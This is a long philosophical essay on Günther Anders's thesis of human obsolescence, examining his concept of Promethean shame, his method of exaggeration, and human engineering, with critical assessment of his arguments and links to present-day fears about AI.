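# Günther Anders on the Obsolescence of the Human, and the Fear of Being Replaced by Machines

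## Who Günther Anders was and what he meant by obsolescence

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-born philosopher of technology who argued that people have fallen behind the machines they make, a condition he called the obsolescence of the human. It begins when machines outdo people at tasks such as lifting or calculating. People then measure themselves by what machines do well, find themselves lacking, and come to count as outdated, both in their own eyes and in how the world they built is run. Anders published the argument in 1956, when television was new and few institutions owned a computer. Artificial intelligence has since brought it a new audience, and Anna Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, points to a present-day discourse about people and their professional skills becoming obsolete. Whether that fear is about something real or rests on a confusion depends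 largely on what "obsolete" means, and Anders used the word in several senses at once.

### Life

Anders was born Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. His father was the psychologist William Stern, now known mostly for the intelligence quotient. In the dedication of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), Anders recalls a book his father had published fifty years earlier, *Person und Sache* ("Person and Thing"), in the hope of defending the person against an impersonal psychology. Anders thought his father had looked for the danger in the wrong place. He wrote that the way human beings actually treat one another, not scientific theory, turns persons into things. Philosophers call this reification, and most of Anders's work concerns a form of it that he believed his father's generation had not encountered.

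Anders studied with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of how things appear in experience), and with Husserl's pupil Martin Heidegger, whom he later attacked for decades. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) dates the pen name Anders, German for "different", to around 1930. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Anders fled to Paris, and three years later he moved to the United States.

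There Anders did odd jobs, including factory work and cleaning for the Hollywood Costume Company (Bolin, 2024, *Unworldliness*). In an endnote to the book, he says that the phrase he heard most often as a worker in California was "forget about it". He took this as an impatient order to know no more than the job required.

In 1950 he settled in Vienna, in what he called the city's "neither-nor", with his second wife, the writer Elisabeth Freundlich (Dries, 2018, *Günther Anders aktuell*). He never held a university chair. He put much of his energy into the campaign against nuclear weapons. He wrote that technology had become "our fate", but he still thought people could act. The 1956 book already ends with a practical proposal that individuals swear in public never to take part, even indirectly, in making, testing or using the bomb.

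### The book and its title

*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* has two volumes, published 24 years apart. The first, from 1956, is subtitled "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution" and contains four long essays on shame before machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the atomic bomb. Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse that he had "cobbled together" the volume, according to Pollman, and several chapters do go back to notes and drafts from his American years. The essays are connected by the idea of a Promethean gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. Anders named it after Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who gave human beings fire.

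The second volume followed in 1980, with a subtitle about the destruction of life in the age of the third industrial revolution. Anders used that term for a stage in which whatever can be made must be made and people become raw material. He planned a third volume but never published it. English readers had only separate essays until 23 December 2025, when the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation of the first volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025).

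Translators have rendered the German noun *Antiquiertheit*, from *antiquiert* ("antiquated"), as antiquatedness, outdatedness and obsolescence. Müller's title settles this old disagreement, for now, in favor of "obsolescence", a word that suits a public worried about its jobs. Pollman considers "antiquatedness" more literal but concedes that it sounds unidiomatic in English. She adds that the German word is itself old-fashioned and rare in ordinary speech. For her, the German title also carries a theme of time and of things out of step with one another, which English readers may miss.

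The difference affects the argument because an obsolete part has been replaced by a newer one, while something antiquated may still be in use but belongs to an earlier time than everything around it. When the title word first appears, in the introduction, Anders clearly means that people lag behind their own products, and he does not yet describe anyone losing a place to a machine. People trail behind with the bad conscience of *Antiquiertheit*, or loiter among their devices like bewildered dinosaurs. He pictures each person as a straggling column in which production marches in front, imagination and feeling limp after it, and the body comes last.

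Still, the text supports Müller's choice of "obsolescence", since Anders also uses *obsolet* in his diary entries and in a mock industrial hymn, where it rhymes with *Gerät* ("device"). The translation is fair as long as the reader remembers that it refers primarily to falling behind and secondarily to being replaced.

### No fixed nature

Human beings can fall behind their world only if it can move ahead of them. Anders's explanation of why they live in such a world goes back to his work around 1930, which he called a negative anthropology.

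On this account, an animal needs only what it can already find in its surroundings. Bolin gives the example of migratory birds, which know their route from birth. A human infant has weak instincts, depends completely on others, and has to learn from experience. No particular world suits human beings in advance, so they build one, which Bolin calls a "world over the world", and they can always rebuild it.

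The 1956 book keeps this view. "Artificiality is the nature of the human," Anders writes in an appendix, and he compares the human endowment to a blank cheque. Nature equips people to live in society, but not in any particular society, so they have to invent the rest themselves. What they invent is arbitrary, and to last it must become binding, which means shaping people's feelings as well as their conduct. This usually happens through habit, until the invented order feels like the natural one. But feelings change much more slowly than institutions and tools, so a society can alter its world faster than its members can adapt to it. People can then become obsolete beside their own products, which could not happen to a creature with a ready-made place in nature, even if it lost that place.

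Anders does not object to artificiality itself. He says that human ways of life cannot be sorted into natural and unnatural, and that the choice between the two is false. *Technological Totalitarianism*, an essay on the website Political Theology, describes his complaint as being about products that people no longer measure by human needs and that far exceed those needs. This is close, but in his 1956 introduction Anders writes less about needs than about capacities. He says that the world people are building may overtax their imagination, emotions and sense of responsibility, and that they may already have built such a world.

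Anders holds that human beings have no fixed nature, which raises the question of why they should not simply adapt to the world of machines, as they adapted to cities and writing. He replies that being unfixed does not make them infinitely elastic. Their ability to produce is boundless, but they are also a more or less definite bodily type. People have great freedom as the stage designers of history, he argues, but far less as actors who must change themselves to suit the set. This reply is sensible, but it makes his thesis partly empirical. We would have to find out how far imagination and feeling can stretch, and Anders himself held that people can widen them on purpose. Because he denies that humans have a fixed nature, he also cannot object to people becoming more like machines on the ground that this is unnatural. He has to show that something in them fails, or that they lose something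 they have reason to keep.

He came to distrust part of his early view for another reason. Human beings look free and unfinished beside animals, but people live among light-bulb factories and radio sets, he writes in a note, not against a background of "bees, crabs and chimpanzees". (He also thought it megalomania to set one species against all the thousands of others, and offered a fable about ants whose universities divide living things into plants, animals and ants.) Engineers rebuild their devices all the time, while the human body stays much as it was in the caves, so beside machines human beings look rigid. The human being is the same in both comparisons, so a claim that people are obsolete depends on what they are being compared with.

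### Arguing from incidents, and exaggerating

Anders called his method occasional philosophy (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*) and described it as a hybrid of metaphysics and journalism. He started from something specific in the present that was opaque and disturbing, such as a remark or a news item, and asked what must be true of people for it to happen. He seldom argued from statistics or surveys. Müller and Christian Dries, the editors of the English edition, end Anders (2025) with a postscript on this method.

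In the introduction, Anders recounts a conference where he spoke about the worldwide flood of pictures in magazines, films and television. He argued that it shows people more and more while giving them less and less insight into how things are connected. A man in the audience called him a "romantic reactionary". When pressed to explain "romantic", the man said that Anders stubbornly insisted on a humane concept of the human. Anders was struck that nobody in the room seemed surprised. He concluded from this exchange that people could now think of human beings by some standard other than a human one.

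Anders expected philosophers to object to his choice of subject. He imagines a rigorist who says that philosophy deals with the general, so anyone who writes about television has left philosophy behind. Anders answers that nobody has ever obeyed this rule, since thinking has to be about something in particular, and that nobody can say how much detail is too much. Philosophers write about "the human", which is one empirical species among many, yet they would laugh at a philosophy of the mosquito. He compares the rigorist to a fool in a folk tale who walls up his own front door because it is neither fully inside nor fully outside, and then freezes to death on the threshold. I see no serious problem with this as a defence of his subject, because an incident can raise a general question as well as any abstraction can. But the parable doesn't show how much a single incident can prove.

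His second method, exaggeration, makes that matter more pressing. Anders warns that some of his descriptions will seem exaggerated because they are. He defends this method in three steps.

Anders begins with the example of microscopes and telescopes, which enlarge things in order to get at the truth. Some things are invisible to the naked eye, and we must either exaggerate them or give up knowing about them.

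Anders wants to describe what the age of machines is doing to people's inner lives, but this is hard to see because feelings lag behind products and the change is unfinished. Some traits are only beginning to appear, while others never take shape and show only indirectly, in panic or breakdown. He concludes that he must exaggerate, describing people as if they had already become what they are struggling to become. He admits that this risks passing off caricatures as likenesses, but he thinks the greater risk is that, without exaggeration, nobody will recognise the direction of the change.

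Last, he argues that an exaggerated description only matches the exaggerated practices of the age. Engineers were already forcing the change by extreme means, including "human engineering", an American term of the time that he used for training and altering the human body to suit machines.

The comparison with the microscope makes Anders's method sound more reliable than it is. A microscope enlarges what is already on the slide by a known factor, and a second observer can check the result. In his second step, Anders extends a trend beyond the point it has reached. That is closer to forecasting, and forecasts of this kind go wrong when the trend changes. A reader of the conference story also cannot tell whether one German in ten thought like the heckler or nine in ten, and the same holds for nearly every state of mind in the book. A well-chosen incident can establish that a state of mind is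 possible and show how its parts fit together, but other evidence is needed to show how common it is.

Anders might have answered that he was not conducting a survey. Jacob Blumenfeld, in The Brooklyn Rail, quotes his remark that he published his words "in order to prevent them from becoming true". In the 1956 book, Anders also looks forward to a day when readers will find its warnings nothing but superfluous pathos. *Günther Anders as Prophet*, another of the Political Theology essays, places him among the prophets, who tell hyperbolic stories and are dismissed by their contemporaries for lack of rigour. A warning should be judged differently from a description, since a successful warning makes itself false. But this also shields it from refutation, because if the disaster never comes, readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the prophet averted it or was wrong.

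### Four senses of "obsolete"

Exaggeration has a further effect. It runs together conditions that are easier to judge apart. A person may be obsolete in any of four senses:

- Outperformed: a machine does some task better than the person does.
- Not needed for work: nobody has a reason to pay the person for working.
- Without influence: what the person wants or does no longer makes a difference to what happens.
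- Without worth: it would be no loss if something else took the person's place.

In ordinary life, one of these can occur without the others. A cyclist is slower than a motorcycle but has no cause for alarm. A pensioner whom no employer needs may still vote and influence an election. A clerk who carries out instructions from a system she cannot question is needed for work but has no influence over it. Worth differs in kind from the other three, because no measurement of performance, employment or power can show that a person lacks it without the extra premise that people are worth what they can do.

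Anders moves among all four. He calls it undeniable that machines surpass people in strength, speed and precision, and that computers surpass them in feats of thought, but he spends little time on this. Loss of influence concerns him far more. He argues that devices together amount to a decision about people, made before they have their turn to decide, rather than neutral means to ends people choose. In what he called Promethean shame, people are ashamed before the high quality of manufactured things and of having been born instead of made, and they judge themselves worthless. Anders did not share that judgment, and he dedicated the book to his father, who had permanently instilled in him the idea of human dignity. His thesis is that people go from being outperformed to feeling worthless because they have adopted the machine's standard, a step that can be widespread without being justified.

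Anders applied all this to everyone. He wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom-bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey, writing from the socialist left, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does, and that he leaves out competition, profit and the way capital shapes technology to its own requirements. Anders seems to be right about the bomb, since fallout harms people whatever their income. Dawsey's objection is strong when applied to work and influence. A machine may outperform a weaver, but her employer decides to dismiss her, and whether she keeps an income or a say afterwards depends on who owns the machine and what the law requires of its owner.

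## The exhibition visitor who hid his hands: shame before machines

On 11 March 1942 Günther Anders joined a guided tour of a technology exhibition that had just opened in California. His companion, whom he calls only T., behaved so oddly that Anders watched him instead of the machines. Whenever one of the more complicated exhibits started running, T. lowered his eyes. He kept his hands behind his back, and he did not speak during the tour or for a long time after they had left.

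In his diary the same day, Anders wrote that he was on the track of a new kind of shame. He called it Promethean shame, a name he kept in his book. He first wrote that T. hid his hands as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy, obsolete tools among such precise machines. He then took back the "as if" because he found it too timid. T.'s behaviour was unambiguous, he wrote, and T. really was ashamed.

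It was much more ambiguous than that. But Anders opened the first long essay in his 1956 book with the diary entries, and he developed the essay's main idea, a new emotion, from their account of a quiet man at an exhibition.

### From lowered eyes to the shame of being born

The entries run from 11 to 15 March. Put in order, the inference goes like this:

1. T. lowers his eyes, falls silent and hides his hands.
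2. People who are ashamed behave this way, because shame shows itself by hiding. T.'s long silence supports the diagnosis, since speaking up would have gone against it.
3. T. is ashamed before the machines. They have the place in his life that people of authority or higher rank had for his ancestors.
4. He is ashamed of his clumsiness and imprecision as a creature of flesh.
5. Behind the clumsiness lies his origin. Engineers calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T. owes his existence to procreation and birth, a blind and very old process that nobody calculated. He is ashamed of having been born instead of made.
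6. T. would therefore rather be a product.

On 13 March Anders fits this into a history of pride. The nineteenth-century self-made man wanted to owe everything, himself included, to himself alone. An endnote connects this attitude with the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, whose "I" posits itself, and with the middle-class revolt against the privileges of noble birth. Anders thinks this Promethean pride has turned into its opposite because Prometheus won too completely. Faced with his own work, he now asks "Who am I anyway?" and feels like the court dwarf of his own machine park. T. still wants to be a product, as the self-made man did, but now because he cannot bear to be something that nobody made.

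The next day Anders compares T.'s mistake with the confusion of maker and thing made that Augustine described in the *Confessions*. Augustine meant idolatry, in which people give a created thing the worship they owe to its creator. T. also ranks the made thing above the maker, but Anders notes that the comparison has a limit. For Augustine, human beings are creatures and the honour belongs to God. At the exhibition human beings are the makers, so T. abases himself by giving the machines honour he owes to himself, whereas Augustine's idolaters were guilty of pride.

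In the last entry, Anders writes that T. presumably regards his birth as a kind of original sin, even if he does not use the term and never puts his disappointment into words. Anders himself supplies the words for T.'s posture, in the mock industrial hymn that he ascribes to Molussia, a country he invented for his fables. Its singers complain that they alone came out obsolete while ever more beautiful devices leave the production line.

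The first four steps at least start from something T. did, but the fifth, which makes the shame "Promethean", has another source. Historical Materialism's *Auschwitz and Hiroshima* traces it to a lecture Anders gave in 1929, before an audience that included Hannah Arendt and Theodor W. Adorno, and then reworked into two French articles. The articles describe a being that discovers it did not posit itself and feels a "shame of origin". Anders confirms in an endnote that he first set out his theory of shame there. He therefore went to the exhibition already believing that human beings are prone to shame at having been born. That belief may have helped him recognise shame that others would miss, but it means T.'s behaviour cannot count as independent support for the theory. The episode adds the claim that machines now set off the old shame. The diary offers one useful detail in support of this,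 that T. dropped his eyes when a machine began to run.

### Three objections

Anders read the entries out to others, who raised three objections. The essay prints them with his replies.

The first objection is that we made these machines ourselves, so pride is the natural attitude, and it is absurd for a maker to blush before his own products. Anders replies that only a small minority of researchers, inventors and experts might with some justification say "we", since the other 99 per cent did not make the machines. Even factory workers cannot take pride in the result, because production is split into so many motions that the finished product bears no trace of any one worker's skill. Most people encounter products only as goods they can or cannot afford. A shopping street is a permanent exhibition of what they do not have, and it gives them more evidence of their insufficiency than of their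 power.

This refutes the idea that everyone is proud, but it also weakens Anders's own argument more than he seems to notice. If T. belongs to the 99 per cent, he is not a Prometheus, and he does not deny himself any honour by admiring what others have built. The comparison with Augustine depends on the "we" that Anders has just rejected. Without it, T. is a visitor looking at the work of cleverer people, which suggests a more ordinary kind of shame.

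Skof (2011), in *Von der prometheischen Scham nach Günther Anders zur möglichen Emanzipation des Menschen*, a diploma thesis from Vienna, proposes something close to this. A person may be ashamed of knowing too little about technology and never being able to create it, and so of being what German computer slang calls the "dumbest assumable user". Skof looks for a remedy in open-source software and shared online work, which can make people feel that technology is a product of the community. If Skof is right, taking part in making technology should relieve the shame, but if Anders is right it should not help much, because engineers are also born rather than made.

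Anders ends his reply by describing how people react when they first see a computing machine at work. He says that a real person shakes his head, murmurs about what the machine can do, and feels half spooked and half ashamed, and that anyone who shouts about what great fellows we are is an invented clown. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* quotes the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who finds this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people encounter generative AI. He may be right, but this is only his impression, and people whose own work AI now does better, such as mathematicians, are better witnesses.

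The second objection is that nobody has ever observed this shame. Anders agrees that observers will rarely catch it, for two reasons. First, familiar kinds of shame arise between people, so there is a witness, but here a person stands before a thing, usually with nobody else looking. Second, ashamed people hide. Because they cannot vanish completely, they become ashamed of being visibly ashamed, and to stop this from building up they act indifferent or brazen. Anders compares them to someone in a torn dress who carries on as though the tear did not exist. He explains the bikini the same way, claiming that Americans undressed because they were so ashamed of seeming puritanical.

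People do cover shame with swagger, but this reply makes the theory too hard to disprove. Anders counted T.'s silence as evidence of shame because an ashamed person would not speak. Had T. joked loudly about the exhibits, Anders could have called the joking a cover. If he would diagnose shame in either case, neither behaviour is evidence for it, and he would need some further sign to tell a man hiding his shame from a man who has none.

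The third objection is that T.'s shame is nothing new, only a symptom of the reification that critics had already discussed at tedious length. Anders answers this objection best. Critics of reification usually complain that a person has been turned into a thing, whereas T. is ashamed of not being one. He has accepted that the machines are superior and deserted to their side, so he despises himself as they would despise him if they could. Anders calls this a second stage in the history of reification, and a third if the attitude has become so automatic that people feel it without making any judgment. In an endnote, he compares it to politics under dictatorship, where threatened people adopt the feelings as well as the standards of those who threaten them.

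Dawsey notes that Anders justified this as an extension of the theory of reification developed by the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács. It does extend the theory, because the old protest that a system treats people like cogs will not move someone who wants to be a thing.

The example Anders gives is much weaker than the distinction. He says that young women will not go out without make-up, and that they feel presentable only when their fingernails have the same dead, polished finish as the devices they handle. In his view, a naked body now means an unprocessed one. He insists that this is the opposite of adornment, since adornment brings out the beauty of a living body while make-up gives the body the beauty of a manufactured thing. But people painted and polished themselves long before factories existed, and he gives no way to tell whether someone with lacquered nails meant to adorn a living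 body or to make it look manufactured.

### What shame is

Anders saves what he calls the strongest objection for the end. According to this objection, genuine shame is always shame before some authority whose gaze one fears. Machines have no eyes, so they cannot see T.'s hands, let alone condemn them. Either T. is deluded or "shame" is only a metaphor. The objector will let Anders say that machines put people to shame, but not that people are ashamed before machines.

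Anders defines shame in section 11 of the essay without relying on machines. He describes it as a failed attempt to identify with oneself. The ashamed person turns to himself and finds something that he both is and is not: "It's me, but it's not me." Other acts directed at oneself, such as remembering, fail occasionally, but shame must fail because this contradiction does not go away. Shame therefore never finishes, and the act decays into a state of confusion that keeps starting over. Grigenti's *Günther Anders* describes Promethean shame as an emotional mood, but Anders rejects the word "mood" for shame in general because a mood is settled and shame keeps oscillating.

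Shame also has two objects, the stain and the authority before whom a person feels it, for which Anders uses the Latin *coram*, "in the presence of". The person turns away from this authority and does not want to be seen by it. Anders thought his teacher Husserl had missed such relations because he studied the mind almost entirely as something that looks at objects, when people are also looked at, chased and hunted.

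Anders's main example is a man ashamed of his hunched back. In one sense the hump is only something he has, but nobody can put his own body aside, so he also is the man with the hump. He feels ashamed before a kind of tribunal on how people ought to be. He sits on it himself and accepts its standard as fully as its straight-backed members do. A moralist will tell him that he has no reason to be ashamed, since he cannot help his back. Anders replies that the man has told himself this all along, in vain, and that he is ashamed *because* he cannot help it.

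According to Anders, the self claims to be entirely free and entirely its own, but it eventually confronts something about itself that it did not choose, such as a body, a sex or an origin. He calls this the "It", in a wider sense than Freud's, or the "ontic dowry", meaning whatever a person receives along with existence. Shame, for Anders, is the self's helplessness in that confrontation. Guilt is secondary, and he points out that people also feel shame at false accusations. He adds that under dictatorships, an accused person's outbreak of shame has often convinced both the jury and the accused that he was guilty.

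Anders then finds a counterexample to his own account. When a stranger asks a small child its name, the child hides in its mother's skirts. The child is surely ashamed, but it was not claiming to be a free self. It still lives as part of the family, and the question forces it to step forward as an "I" before it is ready. Anders therefore reverses his formula, so that here the "It" is ashamed of being an "I". He puts the nervous public speaker and the foreigner abroad in the same class, and suspects this kind of shame is more basic.

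The repair makes the theory very broad. If either side of a person can be ashamed of the other, stage fright fits the formula as well as disgrace does, and it becomes hard to say what would not fit. But the case of the hunched back helps explain shame before machines. Someone who measures minds by speed will not feel better on hearing that no human can help thinking more slowly than a computer, so he has to give up that measure.

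Salinas-Leal (2025), in *Las figuras de Prometeo en La obsolescencia del hombre de Günther Anders*, similarly contrasts Promethean shame with the humiliations that, according to Freud, growing knowledge has dealt to human pride. The philosopher Peter Sloterdijk extended Freud's list to include machines. Those humiliations come from outside. Promethean shame may have an objective standard, Salinas-Leal says, but it arises only when a person judges his own worth by that standard. Two visitors could therefore see the same machine outperform them, and only one might be ashamed.

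### Can a thing without eyes put anyone to shame?

Anders answers the charge of metaphor and the charge about eyes separately.

Anders denies that any expression for a state of mind is "only" metaphorical. If a patient complained of a dull pain, it would be ridiculous for a doctor to dismiss the word because dullness belongs to knives. Anders thinks "dull" names a quality that people understand before they divide it up among the senses, and that they understand a dull knife and a dull pain in the same way. Likewise, he thinks a melancholy person who describes his spirits as heavy experiences them as heavy, and that the name a person gives to a feeling is part of the feeling.

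This is a reasonable view of how people talk about their inner lives, but it does not help with T. The argument depends on the sufferer recognising himself in the word, as the patient does when he calls his pain dull. T. never said he was ashamed. Anders chose the word for him, and an observer's choice can be wrong.

Anders grants that chairs and machines see nothing. He claims only that people, before they start theorising, feel seen by the things around them. As examples, he notes that readers have no trouble when a poet writes that the moon looks down kindly, and that Robinson Crusoe did not run around naked on his island. He also proposes an experiment in which readers try to fully grasp that the table they write at every day has never seen them, and that the picture over their bed hangs in permanent darkness and knows nothing of its own beauty. This thought is so strange, he says, that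 it feels like air from another planet, so the ordinary attitude must be the opposite one. He concludes that people infer that a thing can see from their shame before it: "I am ashamed before what is superior to me, *ergo* it sees me."

Anders is right that emotions do not require accurate beliefs. People can be afraid of ghosts, and they could likewise be ashamed before a machine that sees nothing. But his argument proves less than he wants. If everything visible seems to look back at us, then so do chairs and the moon, yet nobody is ashamed before them. The machine's superiority must therefore explain the shame. And if, as in the backwards inference, the shame comes first and creates the impression of being seen, then that impression cannot have caused the shame.

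Anders gives a better answer in an endnote. The authority before which a person feels ashamed, he writes, is often the person himself, especially in historically late forms of shame. The machine therefore doesn't need to see T. He would need only to have accepted its precision as a standard and to judge his own hands by it.

Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* treats Promethean shame as new because people can feel it alone, with no human being or god to see them. But if Anders is right about Crusoe, or about people who are ashamed before themselves, people can feel other kinds of shame alone too. The novelty would instead be that people measure themselves against a manufactured thing rather than a god, an ancestor or a neighbour.

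### The missed grip

Anders also has to show that shame before machines involves the failed identification he found in other kinds of shame. To do this, he draws on factory work, which he had done himself.

Anders first digresses on jazz, which he hears as machine music. He says its dancers try to merge with the machine in an ecstatic rite, and their faces go blank or glassy. He reasons that people who managed this merger in daily life would not need a rite for it, so they must usually fail. He treats this as a hint rather than proof, but it is weak even as a hint, since people danced to a steady beat long before the assembly line, many of them presumably because they enjoyed it.

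The factory is a much better example. A new worker on an assembly line has to concentrate as hard as he can on becoming automatic. Anders considers this demand contradictory and contrasts it with learning the violin. A violinist also has to adapt to her instrument, but with practice it becomes an extension of her body, whereas the worker has to make himself an organ of the machine.

If the worker succeeds in becoming part of the machine, he does not notice himself as long as the work runs smoothly. Then his mind wanders, or his head aches, or he has an itch, and he misses a grip while the belt moves on. Now he notices himself again, as the thing that went wrong. He judges this leftover self by the machine's standard, much as a loyal party member confesses to a fault and even feels guilty of it. He cannot identify with the leftover self, because a second ago he was a working part, but he cannot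 disown it either, because it has his name and his hands. He looks at his hands in disbelief and is so ashamed that he wants to disappear.

This scene contains all the parts of the theory: a self that the worker both is and is not, something he cannot help, and a standard he shares. It also shows that he is ashamed of falling short of the machine. *On the Soul and Its Discontents* illustrates this shame with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a worker cannot keep up with the belt. Anders mentions the film too, but for the scenes where the worker keeps twitching like a machine after he has left the belt, and he thinks Chaplin got this wrong. He says modern workers are dismayed that something in them has not become a machine part, rather than horrified to find that they have become machine parts.

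The example partly answers the objection, because it shows that "shame" can be the right word for what happens between a person and a machine, which is more than the objector allowed. But Anders leaves out the foreman and the other workers. They may see the missed grip, and wages may depend on it, so the worker could be ashamed before them, and it is hard to know how much shame would remain without them. The worker is also ashamed of something he did, missing a grip. Anders can reply that shame over a deed is always, at bottom, shame at being the one who did it, in this case the one with the clumsy body, but that is still far from shame at having been born.

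Anders also concedes here that readers could take the shame at the exhibition for a mere metaphor, because T. only looked at the machines and compared himself with them in an academic way. He writes that shame does not actually break out in that situation, and that one could dismiss T.'s troubles as an emotional luxury. Seventy pages earlier he had presented T.'s behaviour as unambiguous. Christopher John Müller's *Prometheanism*, which contains an earlier English translation of the essay, also links the feelings Anders describes to moments when people interact with machines. That seems the right place to look for them, but it makes T., with whom the theory began, one of its weaker examples.

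Anders ends the essay by saying that anyone who denies this shame does so because admitting it would make him blush. Like his earlier remark about brazenness, this treats disagreement as evidence for his claim, and it adds no support beyond the assembly line example.

### What T.'s behaviour can prove

One black swan proves that black swans exist, provided everyone can see that it is black. What T. did is clear, but describing it as shame before machines is disputed and depends on five inferences, steps two to six. If each had a four in five chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. Four in five is generous for the step from shame at clumsy hands to shame at having been born.

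T.'s behavior could have other explanations. Visitors often clasp their hands behind their backs at exhibitions, where they are not supposed to touch anything. T. may have been tired, bored, or unable to talk over the noise of machines that had just started up. He may have felt the kind of shame Skof describes, because he did not understand what the guide was saying and hoped nobody would ask. He may have been worried about his job. He may also have been in awe. Anders notes that wonder, like shame, never comes to an end, and a person lost in wonder also falls silent, although he would be more likely to stare than to look at the floor. T.'s lowered eyes are the best evidence for Anders's interpretation, since they fit shame better than boredom or awe.

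They also fit another explanation, which the diary itself suggests. Anders stopped watching the machines and stared at T., so there was an authority in the room who could see him. By Anders's account the odd behaviour came first, so his staring cannot explain how it began, but it could well explain why it continued.

Observation could have distinguished between some of these possibilities. If the machines caused the shame, T. should have behaved the same way when no one else was there, and relaxed in front of a machine that was switched off. If ignorance caused it, a patient explanation from the guide should have helped.

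The Political Theology essay that places Anders among the prophets defends him by arguing that intuition can take in a whole that analysis misses. Anders may well have come to see by intuition that people could be ashamed of not being things, and the idea is worth having even if T. was only tired. But the intuition was about the feelings of T., who was standing next to him and could have been asked. The diary does not record that Anders asked him what had been the matter, even after the exhibition was well behind them and T. had begun to talk again.

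## The flight instructor and the dying patient: two ways humans fall short of products

T. said nothing at the exhibition, but the people in Anders's next two incidents spoke. An American air force instructor told his cadets that man, as nature made him, is a "faulty construction" for the tasks he faces. A dying man in a Californian hospital complained that doctors could not preserve people and kept no spare ones. Anders thinks each man described a defect that people find in themselves once they accept the machine's standard. The instructor's complaint was that the human body is the wrong shape for the machine, and the patient's was that each person exists only once.

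### A construction nobody constructed

According to an endnote, Anders took the instructor's remark from *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen* ("The Future Has Already Begun"), the journalist Robert Jungk's critical report on American laboratories, arms factories and test sites. Anders allows that the instructor may have been joking, but he thinks the remark would be just as revealing as a joke.

A construction is something designed for a purpose, and it is faulty if it serves that purpose badly. Nobody designed the human body to fly a jet, so it cannot be a failed attempt at a pilot. It looks like one only to someone who starts from the aircraft and asks what parts it needs, because the pilot is then a component that fits badly. The instructor has in mind a human being who serves as a device for other devices, and Anders stresses that this differs from the older complaint that people lose to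 machines in a contest. Such a being is not even good raw material, because the body already has a shape, the wrong one, and an engineer would first have to melt it down like scrap iron.

Anders has the instructor reverse the consoling idea that machines are dead and rigid, while people are alive, adaptable and therefore free. Compared with products that manufacturers revise daily, the human body looks rigid, so the instructor regards things as free and people as unfree. In Anders's version of the Icarus myth, the wax on the wings holds, but Icarus himself fails. If he could throw himself off as ballast, his wings could conquer the sky. In this view, people sabotage their own achievements without meaning to.

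The reversal depends on comparing a whole line of products with a single body. One aircraft in 1956 was far more rigid than its pilot, who could learn to fly another type or change careers. Humanity as a whole also changes a good deal, since people revise their languages, skills, institutions and machines. The meaning of "free" shifts too. A lump of clay can take any shape without being free, and if anyone is free here, it is the engineers who reshape the products. Still, Anders's description fits software better than the hardware he knew, because a company can now change the program on a million phones overnight while the users' brains stay much as they were.

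### Three steps of human engineering

People who see themselves as the instructor does will want to do something about it, and human engineering is their attempt to refit the body. An experimenter exposes a body to extreme conditions and watches how it reacts. He does not want to know what the body is like by nature. He is looking for soft spots, where it is still undefined enough for him to reshape it. The procedure goes like this:

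1. Find the point at which a condition is still just bearable.
2. Train the body at that point until the condition becomes a habit.
3. Move the point further out, and train the body again.

A candidate who must withstand icing to operate a machine goes into a freezing installation. One who must withstand low pressure goes into a low-pressure chamber, and one who must withstand strong centrifugal force goes into a centrifuge built for the purpose. Anders compares these ordeals to the puberty rites after which a clan accepts a child as an adult, except that here the machines count as the adults. The procedure aims at a single skill, such as performing a certain grip at a certain altitude within a certain reaction time. The experimenter tolerates the rest of the person as an appendage, much as the makers of a light bulb tolerate its heat.

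Anders got the American term "human engineering" nearly backwards. In the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, it mostly meant fitting machines to people, a discipline now known as ergonomics or human factors. Some of its founding studies came from military aviation. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error", found that in about half of them a pilot had confused one control with another, and recommended better controls. Jungk also mentions efforts to adapt machines to the human psyche, although he thought them still playful or sectarian. *The Human Factor in Space Travel*, a 1958 article in a US Air Force journal, described good prospects for engineering "both man and machine" for flights into orbit. The centrifuges and pressure chambers were real, but Anders left out the engineers who thought the cockpit was the faulty construction.

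The omission affects one of his own examples. In May 1956 an American crew dropped a hydrogen bomb about six kilometres off target because, according to Anders, the pilot had failed to operate a lever. General Thomas Power told reporters that such things happen when you deal with human beings. Anders took Power to be suggesting not only that people make mistakes, but that a human being is out of place beside so perfect a device. Fitts and Jones would have asked whether the lever's position might have contributed to the pilot's error.

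Designers have also dealt with bodies that do not fit by leaving them at home. Anders pictures a lame father who cannot fly with his talented children and sends servants along instead. The servants are the recording instruments in rockets and satellites, which come back like completed questionnaires. Uncrewed probes have since visited every planet in the solar system, while people have gone no further than the neighbourhood of the Moon. If AI follows the same course, most people who are too slow for the machines are more likely to see their work redesigned so that it does not need them than to be rebuilt by an engineer.

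### The machine as customer

Anders thinks that human engineering reverses supply and demand. Advertising had already distorted them, because manufacturers made a product before anyone wanted it and then produced the demand as a second product, in what American firms called the publicity department. Advertisers flattered or bullied customers into a need, but the customers were still the ones who had it, whereas in human engineering, Anders argues, the device has the need. An aircraft could fly higher if it had a pilot who could stand the altitude, so people must make better and better offers of themselves.

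The word "could" carries a moral demand. People come to feel that whatever is technically possible is owed, and then that they have a duty to bring it about. Educators used to say that a gifted child deserved every chance to develop, and Anders thinks people now feel the same way about the gifts of machines. He calls the hydrogen bomb the child prodigy among these machines, and he attributes some of the anger at anti-nuclear protesters to a sense that they are stunting its growth.

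Dawsey's objection that Anders overlooks the interests behind machines applies here too, since it was not the aircraft but the air force that wanted the altitude, with the Soviet Union in mind. Anders's description still explains how the demand can affect people without anyone stating it. Once the aircraft exists and some of its capacity goes unused, the pilot's weakness looks like the cause of the waste, and people forget that somebody decided to build an aircraft hardly anyone could fly.

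### Implants for keeping up with AI

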